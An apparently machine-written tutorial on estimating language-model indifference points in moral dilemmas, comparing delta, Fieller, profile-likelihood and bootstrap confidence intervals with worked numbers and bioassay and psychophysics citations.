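# Confidence intervals and sample sizes for language model indifference points

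## What an indifference point is and what its interval describes

An indifference point is the amount at stake at which a chooser picks each of two options half the time. To measure it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, researchers give a model the same dilemma many times with rising stakes and find where its answers switch. Papers also call the result a threshold, a switch point or a price. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate how many euros must be at stake before a model makes its user wait an hour for an appointment.

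The technique comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli. Psychophysicists vary the strength of a light or tone and record how often a subject detects it. In *Fitting the psychometric function*, Treutwein and Strasburger trace the fitting of curves to such yes-or-no answers back to Gustav Fechner in 1860. Toxicologists use much the same statistics to find the dose that kills half the animals.

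In all these fields the switching amount is an estimate, and a second batch of answers would give a different one. Language model researchers have been slow to account for this. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, criticizes most evaluations for omitting error bars. Two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

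### One dilemma, five stakes levels

In a made-up example, a researcher asks a model whether it would break a promise to spare a stranger a financial loss. She sets the loss at $1, $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000, keeps the rest of the prompt the same, and collects 20 answers at each amount, each in a fresh conversation. The model chooses to break the promise 1, 3, 10, 17 and 19 times, respectively.

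A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws one at random, so identical prompts can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities as computed, below 1 it picks the likelier tokens more often, and at 0 it always picks the likeliest, so 20 repeats in effect give the same answer 20 times. Cedro and colleagues used temperature 1. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) did too, and ran its game of points against pain 50 times per level.

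### The choice curve and its two numbers

To turn five counts into one amount, the researcher fits a choice curve, a formula for the probability *p* of breaking the promise as a function of the stakes. The usual one is the logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx)))

Here *x* is the base-10 logarithm of the stakes, so $1 is 0, $10 is 1 and $10,000 is 4. The curve rises in an S shape from near 0 to near 1. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), it becomes the straight line a + bx. The two options are equally likely where the log-odds are zero, at x = −a/b, so the indifference point is 10^(−a/b) dollars. The slope *b* is the amount the log-odds rise for each tenfold rise in the stakes.

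Software finds *a* and *b* by maximum likelihood. For any pair of values, the curve gives a probability to each of the 100 answers, and the product of these probabilities measures how well the pair fits the answers. The software searches for the pair with the largest product. Treutwein and Strasburger write this product out for psychophysical data. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that answers at one level behave like independent tosses of the same biased coin.

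For the promise example, the search ends at a ≈ −3.17 and b ≈ 1.59. The counts are symmetric around the middle level (1 and 19, 3 and 17), so −a/b is exactly 2 before rounding, and the indifference point is $100.

| Stakes | x | Broke the promise (of 20) | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| $10 | 1 | 3 | 0.17 |
| $100 | 2 | 10 | 0.50 |
| $1,000 | 3 | 17 | 0.83 |
| $10,000 | 4 | 19 | 0.96 |

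With the indifference point held at $100, the 100 observed answers are about 14 times as probable under a slope of 1.59 as under a slope of 1, and over 1,000 times as probable as under a slope of 3. The answers therefore rule out much steeper curves, but a somewhat gentler one is still plausible.

Treutwein and Strasburger remark that the curve is a useful summary whether or not a "true" sensory threshold exists. Likewise, a fitted indifference point of $100 describes a language model's answers to a prompt, even if nothing inside the model corresponds to a price for promises.

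### Why the stakes go on a log scale

The simplest reason not to measure *x* in plain dollars is that the logistic curve then fits the same 100 answers poorly. It puts the indifference point near $1,250, although the model broke the promise 17 times out of 20 at $1,000. It also gives a fitted probability of 34% at $1, where the observed rate was 5%. The four lower amounts all fall in the bottom tenth of the dollar range, and one curve cannot rise steeply there and also fit the answers at $10,000.

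A log scale spaces the levels evenly and makes a move from $10 to $100 the same size as a move from $100 to $1,000. It also keeps the indifference point above zero and expresses its uncertainty as a factor ("within a factor of two") instead of an amount. Cedro and colleagues therefore spaced their 100 rewards logarithmically, from €0.10 to €1,000.

Research on how language models represent numbers also supports using a log scale, though it carries less weight. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that models encode numbers with a compression that resembles the human sense of magnitude, in which neighbouring numbers sit closer together as they grow. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared logarithmic with linear spacing in two small models, for numbers, durations and distances at 16 layers of each model, and logarithmic spacing fitted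 better in all 96 combinations. The models' behaviour fitted this pattern only partly, since one model told numbers apart by their ratio about as finely as people do, but the other did not, and both were at chance on durations and distances. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) measures closeness to a decision boundary in logs, partly because the log measure was easier to decode from a model's internal state. These findings make the log scale a less arbitrary default, which the arithmetic above would justify anyway, but they don't prove that choices in a moral dilemma follow a logistic curve in log dollars.

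### What the slope adds

A slope of 1.59 means that the odds of breaking the promise multiply by about 4.9 with each tenfold rise in the stakes. The stakes have to rise from about $4 to about $2,400 for the probability of breaking it to go from 10% to 90%. This change is very gradual, which the $100 figure alone does not show.

A second model with the same indifference point but a slope of 6 would break the promise 14% of the time at $50 and 86% of the time at $200, compared with 38% and 62% for the model in the example. Someone relying on the second model could almost treat $100 as a strict cutoff, while the example model's choice at $200 is not far from chance.

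In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models factual multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They fitted a logistic curve to abstention as a function of the model's confidence in its answer. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the indifference point was about 77% confidence. The "policy temperature", which is one divided by the slope, was about 20 percentage points, which they interpreted as a soft transition rather than an all-or-nothing rule.

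A curve's location and steepness can change independently, but the location is easier to estimate when the curve is steep. In a simulation in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026), stronger incentives made the simulated chooser's curve steeper while the fitted threshold stayed at 0.50. With the same number of choices, the 90% interval around that threshold shrank from 0.436–0.558 to 0.489–0.511.

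Sampling temperature also changes the slope. When the model's answer is a single token, dividing by the temperature rescales the log-odds between the two answers, so halving the temperature doubles *b* and leaves the indifference point, −a/b, unchanged. In the example, temperature 0.5 would give a slope of about 3.2 around the same $100. Slopes are therefore comparable only between runs at the same temperature. If the model reasons at length before answering, the indifference point may shift too, because the temperature also affects which arguments appear in the reasoning.

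### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation it would have if the study were repeated many times. For a proportion, the formula is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where *p* is the observed proportion and *n* is the number of answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula for tests with yes-or-no scores. At $100 the model broke the promise in 10 of 20 answers, so the standard error is 0.11. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives 28% to 72%.

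If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the method's coverage, which can be well below 95%. Suppose the true chance of breaking the promise at $1 is 5% and each study collects 20 answers. In about 36% of studies, all 20 answers would keep the promise. The formula would then give a standard error of zero and an interval containing only 0%, which excludes the true value. Across all possible outcomes, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 64% of the time.

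The researcher computes the interval for an indifference point on the log scale and converts its ends to dollars, so it looks lopsided in dollars. For example, an interval from $50 to $200 is symmetric around $100 on the log scale because $50 is half of $100 and $200 is double.

### What counts as repeating the study

These definitions all depend on what "repetitions of the study" means. In research on people the meaning is usually clear, because repeating the study means recruiting new people, and the interval describes what they would do on average. A language model has no such population. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, places a model's answers awkwardly between the repeated responses of one participant, which could simply be averaged, and the responses of many people who vary independently. Anyone who enters 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 participants gets an interval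 that is far too narrow for the claim it seems to support. The analyst therefore has to decide what would change in a repetition, and the same 100 answers give a different interval under each decision.

The least demanding choice is to send the identical prompts again. The model, the wording and the five stakes levels stay fixed, and only the random draws change. Lin accepts that answers in fresh conversations may be independent draws in this limited sense, which is all the coin-toss assumption requires. But model answers cost so little that an analyst can collect enough of them to make this interval "infinitesimally small", as *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) puts it, and that paper concludes that sampling variance alone is not an adequate measure of uncertainty. Miller points out that sampling noise can vanish for one-token answers if the provider reveals the token probabilities. The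 researcher can then read the 50% at $100 directly, with no error bar, but she learns nothing about how the model would answer other prompts.

An experiment can also be repeated with a reworded prompt, for example by making the promise to a colleague or asking the question in the first person. Miller treats the questions in a test as draws from an imagined, unlimited "super-population". The variance of a score then has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers, and asking the same questions again reduces only the second. In his example, where difficulty is spread evenly, unlimited resampling removes at most two-thirds of the variance. The same reasoning applies to prompt wordings, so resampling one wording does not reduce the variance between wordings. Cedro and colleagues found that GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait was €5.32 ± 0.3 with the original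 prompt and €2.49 ± 0.2 with a first-person rewrite. These margins come from the fitting procedure for each prompt and don't measure how much the price varies between prompts.

On this view, the 100 answers in the promise example count for far fewer independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses the survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where *n* is the number of answers per group and ρ is how strongly answers within a group resemble one another. If ρ were only 0.1 for answers to the same wording, 100 answers would count for about nine independent ones. The researcher cannot estimate ρ because she used a single wording.

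The remaining possibility is to keep the wording and choose new stakes levels, perhaps $3, $30 and $300. This changes the precision of the estimate, and it can also change the quantity being estimated if the logistic curve doesn't hold. Cedro and colleagues saw some models turn down rewards of exactly €10, €100 and €1,000 while accepting amounts on either side. Every level in the promise example is a power of ten, so a quirk of that kind would affect all five counts, and no interval computed from them would reveal it.

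The right kind of repetition depends on the claim. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to decide what quantity they want to estimate first and then choose the analysis to fit it. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), on the use of models to screen scientific abstracts, recommends that anyone who reports an interval state the population it applies to. A developer who wants to know whether an update has changed the answers to one fixed prompt needs only the same-prompt interval. The claim "this model values a promise at $100" isn't limited to one prompt, so its interval should cover other ways of asking the question, and the researcher has to collect answers to those as well.

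## Intervals computed from the fitted curve

In the promise example, the curve fitted to 100 answers has an indifference point of −*a*/*b* = 2 on the log scale, or $100. Three standard methods convert the uncertainty in *a* and *b* into an interval for the indifference point. All three assume the logistic model is correct and the answers are independent, and they account for only the sampling variance for one wording.

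Most of the difficulty comes from dividing by the slope, *b*. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no finite mean or variance, because the denominator is occasionally so close to zero that the ratio becomes enormous. When the slope is many standard errors from zero, the problem is negligible and the three methods give nearly the same interval.

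### The delta method

Fitting software reports the variances and covariance of *a* and *b* along with their values. For the promise example, Var(a) = 0.421, Var(b) = 0.0847 and Cov(a, b) = −0.169. The covariance is negative because a steeper line has to start lower at $1 to pass through the same middle answers.

The delta method replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation near the estimate. Write x₀ for the estimated indifference point on the log scale. If *a* is off by a small amount δa and *b* by δb, then −a/b is off by about −(δa + x₀δb)/b. The variance of this expression is

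Var(x₀) ≈ [Var(a) + 2x₀Cov(a, b) + x₀²Var(b)] / b²

With x₀ = 2, the numerator is 0.421 − 0.678 + 0.339 = 0.082. Dividing by b² = 2.52 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.18 log10 units. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 2, from 1.65 to 2.35, or about $44 to $226.

*Statistical properties of forced-choice psychometric functions* (McKee, Klein and Teller, 1985) uses an equivalent formula that splits the variance into two parts. The first depends on how precisely the answers determine the curve's height at the centre of the stakes levels. The second comes from error in the slope and grows with the square of the distance between that centre and the indifference point. In the promise example that distance is zero, so error in the slope adds nothing to the standard error. If all the levels lie well below the indifference point, the researcher has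 to extrapolate, and the second part can make up most of the variance.

The standard error is a large-sample approximation. Foster and Bischof (1991), in *Thresholds From Psychometric Functions*, checked it by simulating thousands of data sets from a normal-shaped curve, which closely resembles the logistic. With five levels covering most of the curve, the formula understated the true spread of the midpoint estimates by about 6% on average at 10 trials per level and about 1% at 100.

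### Fieller's method

The statistician E. C. Fieller found a way to avoid the division. Take any candidate *m* for the indifference point on the log scale. The fitted log-odds at *m* are a + bm, and if *m* is the true value they should differ from zero only by sampling error. A sum of normal quantities is also normal, so an ordinary test applies. Fieller's interval contains every *m* that the test does not reject:

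(a + bm)² ≤ z²[Var(a) + 2mCov(a, b) + m²Var(b)], with z = 1.96

Collecting the powers of *m* gives a quadratic:

[b² − z²Var(b)]m² + 2[ab − z²Cov(a, b)]m + [a² − z²Var(a)] ≤ 0

For the promise example, the inequality is 2.194m² − 8.777m + 8.462 ≤ 0, which holds for *m* between 1.62 and 2.38. The interval is about $42 to $239, slightly wider than the delta interval.

von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, give a picture of the same calculation. Plot the slope on the horizontal axis and −a on the vertical axis, and draw an ellipse around the estimate to represent its uncertainty. Each candidate *m* is the steepness of a line through the origin, and the interval consists of the lines that touch the ellipse. They prove that this set has exactly 95% coverage when the data are normally distributed. Estimates from yes-or-no answers are only roughly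 normal, so in a logistic fit the coverage is approximate.

A quantity called *g* indicates how far the two methods will differ:

g = z²Var(b) / b²

*g* is the square of the ratio of the slope's margin of error to the slope, and it is 0.13 in the promise example. When the indifference point lies at the centre of the levels, Fieller's interval on the log scale is wider than the delta interval by a factor of 1/√(1 − *g*). It is 7% wider in this example, and would be 29% wider at *g* = 0.4 and more than three times as wide at *g* = 0.9. McKee and colleagues cite David Finney, who wrote the standard text on such fits, as saying that well-behaved data usually give a *g* below 0.4.

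### Profile likelihood

Profile likelihood computes an interval from the probability of the observed answers, without using variances. The US Environmental Protection Agency describes the procedure for toxicity tests in *Description of Performance and Confidence Intervals for the Revised Up-and-Down Procedure (UDP)* (2001). The analyst fixes the indifference point at a candidate value, uses software to find the best-fitting slope for that value, and records the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the answers). The analyst repeats this for many candidates, and the 95% interval consists of those whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. The 1.92 is half of 3.84, the 95% cutoff of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

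In the promise example, the highest log-likelihood is −38.8. With the indifference point held at $230, the best-fitting slope is 1.47 and the log-likelihood drops to the cutoff of −40.7, so $230 is the upper limit of the interval. The lower limit is about $43.

This interval is symmetric on the log scale only because the counts are symmetric. Suppose another model broke the promise 0, 1, 3, 10 and 17 times at the same five levels. Its indifference point is about $975, and $10,000 is the only level well above it. The answers therefore give little information about where the curve flattens out at the top, so the Fieller and profile intervals both extend further above the estimate than below it on the log scale. The delta interval is still symmetric on that scale by construction.

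| Times the promise was broken (of 20), $1 to $10,000 | Estimate | g | Delta | Fieller | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 10, 17, 19 | $100 | 0.13 | $44–$226 | $42–$239 | $43–$230 |
| 0, 1, 3, 10, 17 | $975 | 0.15 | $430–$2,200 | $430–$2,500 | $440–$2,400 |
| 8, 8, 10, 12, 12 | $100 | 1.36 | $2.30–$4,300 | unbounded | unbounded |

Very small data sets can produce more lopsided intervals. In one of EPA's examples, with six animals at three doses, the estimate was 553 mg/kg and the interval ran from 93 to 2,258 mg/kg. The lower limit was about one-sixth of the estimate, and the upper limit was about four times the estimate.

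### When the slope could be zero

The model in the last row of the table hardly responds to the stakes, breaking the promise 40% of the time at $1 and 60% at $10,000. Its fitted slope is 0.24 with a standard error of 0.145, so a slope of zero is within the margin of error, which is the condition for *g* to exceed 1. The coefficient of m² in Fieller's quadratic is then negative, and for these counts the inequality holds for every *m*, so the interval is unbounded. The profile interval is also unbounded, because a flat curve at 50% is compatible with any indifference point and its log-likelihood is only 1.45 below the maximum.

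An interval that excludes no amount is correct here because the 100 answers are compatible with a horizontal line at 50%. They are also compatible with slightly tilted lines that cross 50% at a millionth of a cent or at a trillion dollars, so any finite interval would exclude amounts that the data do not rule out. The delta method nevertheless gives an interval of $2.30 to $4,300, which is wide but lies inside the tested range and so looks like a finding. The method divides by the fitted slope without allowing for the possibility that the true slope is zero.

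Franz cites a theorem, due to Gleser and Hwang, that makes the point general: if a method for ratios can never produce unbounded limits, its coverage can fall arbitrarily far below the stated level. The theorem also applies to ordinary bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Penalized Fieller's Confidence Interval for the Ratio of Bivariate Normal Means*, show the effect in simulations. They drew 10,000 data sets of 20 normally distributed pairs for each of several denominators, from very strong to very weak, and computed 95% intervals:

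| Chance of detecting that the denominator isn't zero | Fieller unbounded | Fieller coverage | Delta coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost 100% | 0% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| 80% | 20.5% | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| 40% | 60.5% | 94.7% | 88.4% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

If the true slope in the promise example is 1.59, that chance is above 99.9%, so the delta interval is reasonable there. Fieller's method keeps its coverage in the lower rows of the table only because its unbounded intervals contain the true value and so count toward coverage.

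Wang and colleagues object that the true ratio must be finite, so an unbounded interval is less informative than a finite one. They propose a modified Fieller interval that is always finite. Its coverage was at least 95% when the chance of detection was 60% or more, but only 83.7% when that chance was 20%, as one would expect from the theorem. A researcher may have good reasons to dismiss an indifference point of a trillion dollars, but those reasons come from outside the experiment, and she should state them instead of relying on an approximation to rule that value out.

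An unbounded set can also exclude a range of values in the middle. *Fiducial Generalized Confidence Interval for Median Lethal Dose (LD50)* (E, Hannig and Iyer, 2009) reproduces some classic examples with five animals at each of five doses, numbered −2 to 2 on a log scale. When 2, 2, 4, 3 and 5 animals die, Fieller's set contains every value except those between 0.59 and 62.76. Most of the animals died, so a gently rising curve crosses 50% far below the tested doses and a gently falling one crosses it far above them.

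Two of the other examples show how suddenly this can happen. With deaths of 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, the delta interval is −1.66 to 0.44 and Fieller's is −3.36 to 0.75. If one more animal survives the top dose, the delta interval widens modestly, to −1.86 to 0.95, while Fieller's becomes the whole real line. The likelihood interval is still finite but runs from −11.59 to 1.65.

Researchers sometimes choose the delta interval because it looks more sensible. *Effective doses of propofol and oliceridine fumarate for painless hysteroscopy* reports a *g* of 0.884 for the anaesthetic propofol. For the dose that works in 95% of patients, the delta interval was 1.840 to 2.605 mg/kg and Fieller's was 2.015 to 8.305 mg/kg. The researchers chose the delta interval as their main result, partly because 8.305 mg/kg is far above any clinically relevant dose. Fieller's upper limit was that high because the study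 had barely established a slope, which the delta interval doesn't show.

Dropping the unbounded cases is no better, because, as Franz points out, reporting a ratio only when its interval is bounded can make the coverage of the reported intervals arbitrarily low. Someone who compares 10 language models and leaves out the three with flat curves is doing this. Sitter and Wu (1993), in *On the Accuracy of Fieller Intervals for Binary Response Data*, more usefully suggest collecting more data at other levels, or reconsidering what the 50% point means when responses don't depend on the dose (cited by E and colleagues).

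### The slope's own interval

The interval for the slope is simpler to compute because the slope is not a ratio. The standard error is the square root of 0.0847, or 0.29, and 1.59 ± 1.96 × 0.29 gives about 1.0 to 2.2. The profile method, with the roles of slope and indifference point swapped, gives 1.08 to 2.24, which extends further above the estimate than below it.

At a slope of 2.2, the stakes have to rise about a hundredfold for the probability of breaking the promise to go from 10% to 90%. At a slope of 1.0, they have to rise more than ten-thousandfold. The researcher can be fairly confident that the indifference point is within about a factor of two of $100, but she can't tell whether the model's switch is spread across two powers of ten or four.

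The slope is usually harder to estimate than the location because answers near the 50% point, which are the most informative about the location, provide almost no information about the slope. In the promise example, the 20 answers at $100 supply about 40% of the information on the indifference point and none on the slope. Information on the slope comes from levels further out, where answers are nearly unanimous and one or two exceptions strongly affect the estimate. Foster and Bischof simulated five levels between the 16% and 84% points with 10 trials at each, scaling the curve so that the two errors were comparable. The standard deviation was 0.21 for the midpoint and 0.33 for the slope. Spreading the levels twice as far apart changed these to 0.25 for the midpoint and 0.29 for the slope.

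Small samples also make slopes look too steep. If one answer at each end of the promise data had been different, making the counts 0, 3, 10, 17 and 20, the indifference point would stay at $100 but the slope would rise from 1.59 to 2.03. Changing one answer at each end in the opposite direction, to 2 and 18, would lower the slope only to 1.31. Overestimates and underestimates therefore don't cancel out, and the average estimate is too high. A standard approximation puts the bias at about 0.08 for 20 answers per level and about 0.3 for five. In the extreme case, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step. E and colleagues simulated five doses with six animals each and a true slope of 2, and 183 of their 1,000 data sets had no finite slope estimate. A steep slope from a few answers per level is thus weak evidence that a model treats some amount as a strict cutoff.

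### From log stakes back to dollars

Converted back to dollars, the delta interval of 2 ± 0.354 runs from $44 to $226, which is $100 divided and multiplied by 10^0.354, or 2.26. It extends $56 below the estimate and $126 above it. A report can give the two endpoints or say "within a factor of 2.3", but "$100 ± $91", which uses half the width as the margin, would describe a different interval, from $9 to $191.

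Applying the delta method directly to the dollar amount causes a similar problem. The standard error is then 100 × 2.303 × 0.18, or about $42 (2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10). The interval is $18 to $182, although the answers and the fitted curve are the same. With half as many answers in the same proportions, the lower limit would be about −$15, which is meaningless as an amount at stake. Åstrand's *Log likelihood profile intervals for ED50* notes that profile intervals avoid this problem because they are unaffected by any transformation that preserves order. An amount that fits the answers well enough on one scale also does so on the other. Fieller's interval avoids the problem too, as long as the test uses the fitted log-odds.

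### How the methods performed in bioassay

Bioassay researchers have compared these intervals for decades, usually for the dose that kills or affects half the subjects. An early simulation by Abdelbasit and Plackett suggested that the delta and Fieller intervals have similar coverage. Sitter and Wu compared them in theory and in a larger simulation, and found Fieller's intervals generally superior. Faraggi, Izikson and Reiser (2003), in *Confidence intervals for the 50 per cent response dose*, still described the choice among delta, Fieller and likelihood intervals as controversial.

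E and colleagues tested all three methods on six designs with five to nine doses and 6, 10 or 20 animals per dose, simulating 1,000 data sets for each combination. The scored coverage of all three was well below 95% with small groups and approached 95% with larger ones. But this scoring counted Fieller and likelihood sets as failures whenever the slope was not significant, even though a set that covers the whole line must contain the true dose. When E and colleagues left out the problem data sets, Fieller's intervals covered the true dose more than 95% of the time, while the delta and likelihood intervals sometimes covered it less often than that. Leaving out those data sets creates the selection problem that Franz describes. Neither score is coverage in the usual sense, so the study is better evidence on width. The delta intervals were the shortest and Fieller's the longest in most of the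 designs.

Wang and colleagues fitted logistic curves to three real data sets and simulated 10,000 new data sets from each fit. They counted unbounded intervals as covering the true value. The values of *g* below follow from their published slopes and standard errors.

| Data set | g | Fieller coverage | Fieller unbounded | Delta coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett: nine doses, steep curve | 0.05 | 95.6% | 0% | 93.9% |
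| Pain relief in labour: five doses, 50 women | 0.31 | 97.4% | 14.5% | 90.8% |
| Insecticide on beetles: six doses, flat curve | 0.44 | 94.9% | 14.4% | 98.5% |

The pain-relief study is the closest to the promise example, with five levels and half as many observations, and its delta interval missed the true dose almost twice as often as it should. For the beetles, the delta interval missed less often than it should, so widening it slightly would not correct it in both studies. The unbounded Fieller intervals probably have different causes in the two studies. At 99% confidence, the share of unbounded intervals rose to 34% for the beetles, as expected with a weak slope, but stayed at 14.5% for the pain-relief data. The pain-relief curve is steep and the groups are small, so some simulated samples probably had no finite slope, and the variance formulas fail in such samples.

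Wang and colleagues suggest that likelihood intervals may be more reliable when the curve is extremely flat or steep. For small samples, Paige, Chapman and Butler (2011), in *Small Sample LD50 Confidence Intervals Using Saddlepoint Approximations*, report better coverage than the classical Fieller and likelihood methods give. With 100 answers and a *g* of 0.13, the choice of method moves the upper limit only from $226 to $239. But a researcher who fits curves to dozens of models will find weaker slopes than that, and a slope that is just significant (p = 0.046, for example) has a *g* of about 0.96. Profile or Fieller intervals are therefore the safer default, with *g* reported next to each one.

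## Bootstrap intervals

The delta, Fieller and profile methods use large-sample theory to calculate how much an estimate would vary over repeated studies. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, uses simulation instead. A computer simulates the study a few thousand times and fits a curve to each simulated dataset, and the spread of the resulting estimates gives the interval. This takes only computing time because it needs no new responses from the language model, but it also adds no information about the model.

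### The algorithm

In the promise example, a parametric bootstrap has four steps:

1. Take the probabilities of breaking the promise from the fitted curve: 0.04, 0.17, 0.50, 0.83 and 0.96.
2. At each stakes level, draw 20 random answers with that level's probability.
3. Fit a new logistic curve to the five new counts, and record its indifference point and slope.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 1,999 times.

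Each simulated data set is called a resample. One resample might have counts of 1, 4, 8, 16 and 19, which give an indifference point of $127 and a slope of 1.44. Another might have counts of 0, 4, 12, 17 and 19, which give an indifference point of $79 and a slope of 1.69.

The nonparametric version changes only step 2. The computer draws 20 answers with replacement from the 20 that the model gave at that level, which amounts to using the observed proportions (0.05, 0.15, 0.50, 0.85 and 0.95) instead of the fitted ones. *ExpSeek* (2026) applies a similar method to programs that browse the web. It fits a logistic curve to whether a program's step was correct, given how uncertain the model was, and uses 1,000 nonparametric resamples to put an interval around the curve's midpoint.

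The two versions differ little in the promise example because the curve fits well. They differ more when all answers at a level agree. If none of 20 answers broke the promise, every nonparametric resample has a zero there, while the parametric version draws from a small positive probability. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function* (2001), argue for the parametric version. Anyone who fits a curve has already assumed its shape, so simulating from it needs no further assumption, whereas the nonparametric version treats each noisy proportion as exact. They also doubt that two observers with identical fitted curves should get different intervals. These arguments depend on the curve being right, because parametric resamples smooth away any quirk a model has at, say, $1,000, which nonparametric resamples would keep.

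Both versions treat the answers at a level as independent. They also assume that estimates scatter around the fitted curve in the simulation much as they would around the true curve in real studies, which Wichmann and Hill call the bridging assumption. To check it, Wichmann and Hill rerun the bootstrap from eight other plausible curves and keep the widest interval.

### Percentile and BCa intervals

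The percentile interval is the simplest to compute. The researcher sorts the 1,999 indifference points, and the 50th and 1,950th are the limits of the 95% interval. Like the profile interval, it doesn't depend on whether she works in dollars or log dollars. For the promise example, it should be close to the delta method's interval of $44 to $226. The limits vary a little between runs of the simulation. The lower limit's standard error is about $1 with about 2,000 resamples and would be about $5 with 100.

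Percentile limits are misleading when the estimate is biased. A slope fitted to a small sample tends to be too steep, and slopes fitted to resamples from that curve tend to be steeper still. The percentile interval therefore sits too high. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval uses the same sorted list but picks different positions in it. Hill (2001), in *Testing Hypotheses About Psychometric Functions*, gives the formula, which replaces each percentile with

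Φ(w + (w + z) / (1 − ξ(w + z)))

Here Φ converts a normal score to a probability, and *z* is −1.96 for the lower limit and 1.96 for the upper. The bias correction *w* is the normal score of the share of resampled estimates that fall below the original one. The acceleration ξ corrects for skewness, and Hill computes it from the skewness of the log-likelihood's derivative across resamples. If *w* and ξ are both zero, the formula returns the usual 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

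If 44% of the resampled slopes in the promise example fall below 1.59, then *w* is −0.15, and with ξ at zero both limits move down, to the 1.2th and 95.1st percentiles. For the indifference point, *w* and ξ are essentially zero because the counts are symmetric, so the BCa and percentile intervals agree.

In theory, with N answers, the coverage error of a BCa interval shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and that of a percentile interval only in proportion to 1/√N. Hill points out that these rates do not determine which method is better at a given sample size, because their constant factors can differ.

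### Against the formulas, on curves from 0 to 100%

Foster and Bischof compared the parametric bootstrap with the standard large-sample formula in 12 designs, with 15 to 900 trials in total. They measured how far each method's average standard error was from the true spread of the estimates. One set of designs closely resembles the promise example, with five levels where the true curve is at 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%:

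| Trials in total | Midpoint, bootstrap | Midpoint, formula | Slope, bootstrap | Slope, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −7.4% | −5.3% | −6.4% | +21.6% |
| 50 | −7.2% | −5.7% | −1.5% | −4.7% |
| 500 | −4.7% | −1.4% | −2.3% | −1.5% |

In these designs, the bootstrap's advantage is confined to the slope in small samples, although the title of their paper refers to the bootstrap's "superiority". In the most extreme case, a design with 15 trials at three levels, the formula overstated the slope's standard error by 32% and the bootstrap understated it by 5%. For the midpoint, the formula was slightly more accurate in all three rows of the table.

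Some of the bootstrap's shortfall probably comes from how Foster and Bischof handled outliers. They used only 100 resamples per data set and pulled in the most extreme estimates at each end. Pulling in two values at each end lowers the standard deviation of 100 normally distributed values by 3% to 4%, about the size of the error in their large designs. *Bootstrap Thresholds* (Foster and Bischof, 2022) describes their later software, which computes standard deviations from percentiles instead. They recommend confidence intervals when the estimates are not roughly normal, and suggest considering the bootstrap when the total is somewhat below 100 trials, or at higher totals if the levels are badly spaced.

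Hill tested the coverage of whole intervals, using seven placements of six levels and totals of 120, 240, 480 and 960 trials. For each of the 28 combinations, he simulated 500 experiments and drew 1,999 resamples from each. His target was 95.4%, the coverage of two standard errors on either side of a normal estimate. When the curve ran from 0 to 100% and the fit assumed that range, BCa intervals for the midpoint covered the true value 95.2% of the time on average, and percentile intervals did equally well. Fieller's intervals, formerly called fiducial limits, were just as accurate.

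Hill also checked whether the intervals missed equally often on both sides. Intervals that always miss on the same side can have the right coverage and still mislead anyone testing whether a value is too high or too low. For slopes, percentile intervals had good overall coverage but were shifted too high, as expected from the upward bias. BCa intervals were better balanced, but intervals from ordinary standard errors again did as well as BCa. Hill therefore recommends the standard error formulas for this case, since they require much less computation.

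The ranking changed when the simulated subjects occasionally gave stray answers regardless of the stimulus and the fit had to estimate how often. BCa intervals for the midpoint then covered the true value only 88.4% of the time on average, while percentile intervals stayed closer to the target coverage. Every method got worse for slopes. A researcher who adds a stray-answer rate to the curve therefore has reason to prefer the percentile interval for the indifference point.

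### Detection tasks and value dilemmas

Much of the psychophysical advice in favour of the bootstrap comes from detection experiments, in which a subject typically hears two intervals and says which one contained a faint tone. A subject who doesn't hear the tone will still be right half the time by guessing, so the curve runs from 50% to 100%. A value dilemma has no correct answer to guess, and a model may almost never break its promise at $1, so its curve can run from 0 to 100%.

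Each answer to a value dilemma gives more information than an answer in a detection task, where guessing alone gets half the answers right. Let F be the height of the underlying S-shaped curve, from 0 to 1, so that the share of correct answers in the detection task is 0.5 + 0.5F. In large samples, one dilemma answer gives as much information as (1 + F)/F detection answers. This ratio is about two near the top of the curve, where F is 0.96, and three at the midpoint. It rises to 26 near the bottom, where F is 0.04, because most correct detection answers there are guesses. Trial counts recommended for detection tasks are therefore too high for value dilemmas.

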